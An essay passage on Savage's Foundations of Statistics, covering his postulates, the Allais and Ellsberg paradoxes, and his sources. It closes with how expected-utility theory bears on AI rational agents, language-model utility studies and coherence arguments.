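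The machine could avoid this by sometimes choosing at random, but a fixed rule works too. In 2002, Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer analysed a rule that adds a bonus to each lever's average. The bonus is larger for levers the machine has seldom tried, so the machine eventually returns to a lever that began badly. The expected total loss from pulling worse levers grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, which is the best possible rate for such problems.

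Some machines need no deliberate exploration. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025), Aleksandrs Slivkins, Yunzong Xu and Shiliang Zuo worked out when a machine can succeed by always choosing what looks best so far. Roughly, it succeeds if the payoffs from any inferior option would eventually be enough to show that the option is inferior. If the machine knew that one lever paid 0.6 and the other 0.5, but not which was which, it could pull the worse lever until the average settled near 0.5, and then switch. Without that knowledge, it could infer nothing about the other lever from an average of 0.5, so it would have to explore.

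Randomness is more useful when the machine must make many choices before it gets any results, because a simple fixed rule would repeat the same choice until results arrived. In 2011, Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li found in simulations that a randomised method coped better with such delays than a fixed rule that used bonuses.

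## The Foundations of Statistics and the model of a rational agent

Savage was already writing *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972) when he argued with McCulloch and MacKay in March 1951. The first seven chapters describe an ideal person choosing under uncertainty. If the person's choices obey seven postulates, they choose as if maximising expected utility, using probabilities that can be inferred from those choices.

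### States, consequences and acts

A state is a description of the world that includes everything relevant to the decision. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to every state. In Savage's example, someone is finishing an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
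| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The cook may also not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette. The states must then cover that uncertainty too, so there are four instead of two. An act can include a plan, so breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it turns out rotten is a single act.

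### The seven postulates

The first postulate says that the person can compare any two acts and that their preferences are transitive.

The second comes from the sure-thing principle, which Savage introduced with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

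The full principle applies to any two acts, f and g, and any event. If a person would not prefer f to g knowing that the event had happened, or knowing that it had not, then they do not prefer f to g now. If they would also definitely prefer g to f knowing that the event had happened, and they do not think the event virtually impossible, then they definitely prefer g to f now.

This wording relies on what the person would prefer if they knew something, and the theory has not defined such preferences. The postulate itself avoids the problem by requiring that, if two acts have the same consequences whenever an event does not happen, replacing those shared consequences with other shared ones does not change the preference between the acts.

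According to the third postulate, learning that an event has happened doesn't change which consequences a person prefers. One apparent counterexample is someone going on a picnic who prefers a new bathing suit to a new tennis racket, then changes their mind on learning that there will be no water nearby. Savage replied that buying either one is an act, and that the consequences are experiences such as swimming with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless racket while the friends swim.

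Under the fourth postulate, someone who would rather bet on the brown egg being good than on the white one to win a dollar should make the same choice to win a penny. Savage could then define the more probable event as the one the person would rather bet on. The fifth postulate excludes anyone who doesn't care what happens to them.

The sixth postulate says that if a person prefers one act to another, they can divide the states into a finite number of events, each so unlikely that changing one act's consequence there, even to something very good or very bad, would not reverse the preference. The seventh extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. It says that if a person likes one act no better than each possible consequence of a second, they like the first act no better than the second.

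### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the farmer worried about rain has a coin they consider fair. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of heads and tails. If the farmer would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of these sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on rain, the farmer's probability of rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. More tosses would narrow the range.

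Savage proved that anyone who obeys the postulates has exactly one set of personal probabilities. They also have a utility scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit, and they always prefer the act with the higher expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from gambles whose odds are known. As Giocoli notes, they interpreted those odds as frequencies in a long run of trials. That interpretation works for a roulette wheel but not for a particular presidential election, which happens only once. Savage's theory derives a probability for such an event from how a person would bet on it.

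The theory does not specify which probabilities a person should start with, so two people can follow it and still disagree. But evidence can bring their probabilities closer. Suppose a batch of shells contains either 10% or 30% duds, and one inspector gives the higher figure a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. They test 40 shells and find 12 duds. That result is about 467 times as likely if the batch has 30% duds than if it has 10%, so the inspectors' probabilities rise to about 0.9998 and 0.98. Savage proved more generally that a person who keeps making relevant observations can expect to become nearly certain of the truth, unless they gave it a probability of zero at the start.

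### Allais's choices

In 1952 Savage debated the sure-thing principle with the French economist Maurice Allais at a colloquium in Paris. Allais had devised two choices that seem to show reasonable people violating the principle. The first is between gambles 1 and 2, and the second between gambles 3 and 4. With Savage's payoffs, a lottery with 100 tickets could produce all four gambles.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
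|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they would rather have a certain fortune than take even a small risk of getting nothing. Many of them also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize in gamble 4 is five times as large.

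No utility scale fits both preferences. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $2,500,000 a utility of 1 and $500,000 a utility of *x*. Preferring gamble 1 means that *x* is greater than 0.1 + 0.89*x*, so *x* is above 10/11. Preferring gamble 4 means that 0.1 is greater than 0.11*x*, so *x* is below 10/11.

Savage himself first chose gambles 1 and 4. He then reasoned that if the winning ticket was between 12 and 100, his choice in either pair made no difference. For tickets 1 to 11, both pairs offered the same choice between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in 11 of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the sure money, so he kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3.

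He regarded the switch as correcting an error, and compared it to the change of mind of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly different. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car.

Savage's reasoning explains the sure-thing principle well but doesn't independently support it, because, as he said himself, it amounts to applying the principle repeatedly. Someone who values certainty for its own sake can reply that tickets 12 to 100 do matter, because they make gamble 1 risk-free and leave gamble 3 very risky. Savage accepted that anyone who still held both preferences after careful thought would have to abandon or modify the principle. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed students arguments for both sides in 1974, most of those who had violated the principle kept their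 original choices.

Allais's problem originally specified only the odds of each prize. The lottery table also specifies which tickets win under each gamble, so using it to settle the original problem assumes that only the odds matter. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposes refocusing the debate on this assumption and on transitivity.

### Unknown odds and small worlds

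In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. He suggested that many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of personal probabilities fits both.

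Savage never published a proper reply. Zappia, who studied Savage's letters, found that Savage never denied deliberately violating his own postulates when he considered Ellsberg's urns. He was willing to consider different postulates if his critics could state them precisely, but neither Ellsberg nor his ally William Fellner managed to do so.

Taken literally, the theory requires a person to choose one plan for the rest of their life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". He restricted it to "small worlds", simplified descriptions of a single decision, but could not give a complete rule for choosing them. A small world can satisfy every postulate and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose someone thinks a dry summer and a wet one are equally likely, but would value a convertible three times as much in the dry one. If the car were the prize, they would bet as if the probability of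 a dry summer were 0.75.

*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy. The analysis compares a real decision to a gambler's decision in a game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. It would be misleading for the convertible, because a gambler's prize normally has the same value whichever number comes up.

### Did the conferences influence the book?

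According to the acknowledgements in *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage spent the academic year 1951–52 in France on a Fulbright grant, working on the book. This is probably why he missed the ninth conference in March 1952. The acknowledgements contain no sign that the conferences contributed to the book. Savage thanks 15 people by name for criticism and encouragement, none of whom was a core member of the conferences, and the Macy Foundation is not among the four organisations he thanks for support.

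The author index has no entry for McCulloch, Pitts or MacKay. Wiener and Shannon appear on one page, where Savage discusses a measure of how strongly an observation can be expected to favour one hypothesis over another. He cites Wiener's *Cybernetics* and Shannon's work on communication, but says their ideas "seem rather far from statistics". He therefore knew about two of the conferences' main subjects but made little use of them.

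Some passages would have suited the conferences. Savage says that people and animals may make decisions through similar psychological mechanisms, and that a theory of individual choice may also apply to families, corporations or nations. He also considers allowing some acts to be incomparable, but guesses that this would not be fruitful. McCulloch would have disagreed, but Savage doesn't mention him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already questioned whether people can compare all alternatives.

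The dates also make it less likely that the 1951 disputes shaped the theory. Giocoli found the core of the book in the abstract of Savage's 1949 talk to the Econometric Society. Savage already wanted to combine Wald's view of statistics as a way of choosing actions with the personal probabilities of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. He also mentioned von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility.

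The abstract also touches on randomness, the subject of his later argument with MacKay. Statisticians randomise many experiments, but de Finetti's theory gave them no reason to do so. Savage counted this against the theory in 1949, two years before he argued against randomness at the conference.

Savage credited de Finetti as the main source of his view of probability, and a passage by de Finetti suggested the method of using bets to find out what a person believes. He described his treatment of utility for gambles as "virtually copied" from von Neumann and Morgenstern, although he took responsibility for using it as a guide to how people should choose. Much of the material in the second half of the book came from Wald's work. The book also cites Savage's two papers with Friedman and Friedman's attempt to apply utility to decisions about a whole life.

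Zappia adds the influence of the Cowles Commission, a group of mathematical economists in Chicago who wanted to make economics more rigorous. Savage was indirectly affiliated with it while he was writing *The Foundations of Statistics*.

Of these people, only von Neumann was also a core member of the conferences. But he and Savage had worked together during the war, and his book with Morgenstern came out in 1944, so Savage could easily have learned about utility without the conferences. Unrecorded conversations at the early meetings may still have helped him, though the only known evidence for this is that some of the same people were working on related subjects at the same time.

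### The second half of the book

As Giocoli explains, Savage hoped to show that standard statistical methods, developed by people who thought of probability as a long-run frequency, would also make sense to someone with personal probabilities. He set out to justify these methods, not overturn them, and planned to use the minimax rule at first and then replace it with his own theory.

To do this, he needed a reason for someone with personal probabilities to use the minimax rule, and he found one in group decisions. Suppose two people must choose together between act A, which loses 10 in state 2, and act B, which loses 10 in state 1. One gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Each expects to lose 1 from their preferred act and 9 from the other. If they toss a fair coin, each expects to lose 5, so neither gives up more than 4. A group can therefore have a good reason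 to toss a coin even though neither member would toss one alone.

Savage's larger plan, to justify the standard statistical methods, failed. In his preface to the second edition, he wrote that he had examined one method after another in the book without finding the promised justification. He now considered minimax rules and almost all significance tests of a common type ill-founded. He joked that only Freud could explain how his promise had survived so many revisions.

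By 1962 Savage had stopped trying to preserve standard practice. In *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice*, published that year, he said his attitude had "changed materially" since *The Foundations of Statistics*, and he asked statisticians to join a movement that would affect everything from elementary teaching to advanced research.

The first half succeeded in a different field, economics. Economists now usually define a rational agent as someone who maximises expected utility using personal probabilities and revises those probabilities correctly when new evidence arrives. John Harsanyi and others extended this model to games in which players are uncertain about one another. Giocoli tentatively suggests that the model succeeded because economists already thought of rationality as consistency and because American business schools were changing after the war.

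### The rational agent in AI

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a similar model in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They define a rational agent as one that selects whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and its built-in knowledge. When the results of actions are uncertain, this usually means maximising expected utility. An engineer who builds such an agent typically specifies utilities and probabilities and calculates the choice from them, whereas Savage started with choices and derived utilities and probabilities.

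Researchers who study language models also have to infer utilities from choices, because nobody writes the utilities down. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and estimated utilities from their answers. They also asked about gambles over such outcomes. In larger models, the utility estimated for a gamble was generally closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, and circular preferences were rarer. This is good evidence that the larger models' answers roughly fit the theory, but answers that fit well on average can still include regular exceptions such as Allais's. The answers also don't show whether a model would pursue the same preferences through a long series of actions.

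Researchers disagree about whether capable AI systems must come to maximise expected utility. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself would tend towards maximising it, because inconsistent preferences waste resources, as in the money-pump argument.

Elliott Thornley answered this kind of argument in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). A system that finds some options incomparable can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it would not need to rank everything on one scale. Rohin Shah had made a different objection in 2018, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the exact series of events the behaviour produces and 0 to every other. We can therefore predict very little from the claim that a system maximises utility unless the claim also specifies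 what the system values.

Savage's theorem cannot settle this dispute, because it shows what follows from obeying the postulates and gives no reason to expect that a machine will obey them. Omohundro's argument holds only if training or competition creates pressure against every kind of violation. Such pressure is plausible for circular preferences that waste resources, but much less so for treating options as incomparable when doing so wastes nothing.

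No real machine could obey the theory completely either. Savage's ideal person already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, including the ten-thousandth digit of pi. Savage considered treating calculation as an act that itself takes effort, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression", presumably because deciding how long to calculate also takes calculation.

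No source shows Savage discussing dangers from machines. His recorded argument with MacKay was about efficiency and the imitation of human behaviour, and the index of his book has no entry for machines, computers or automata.
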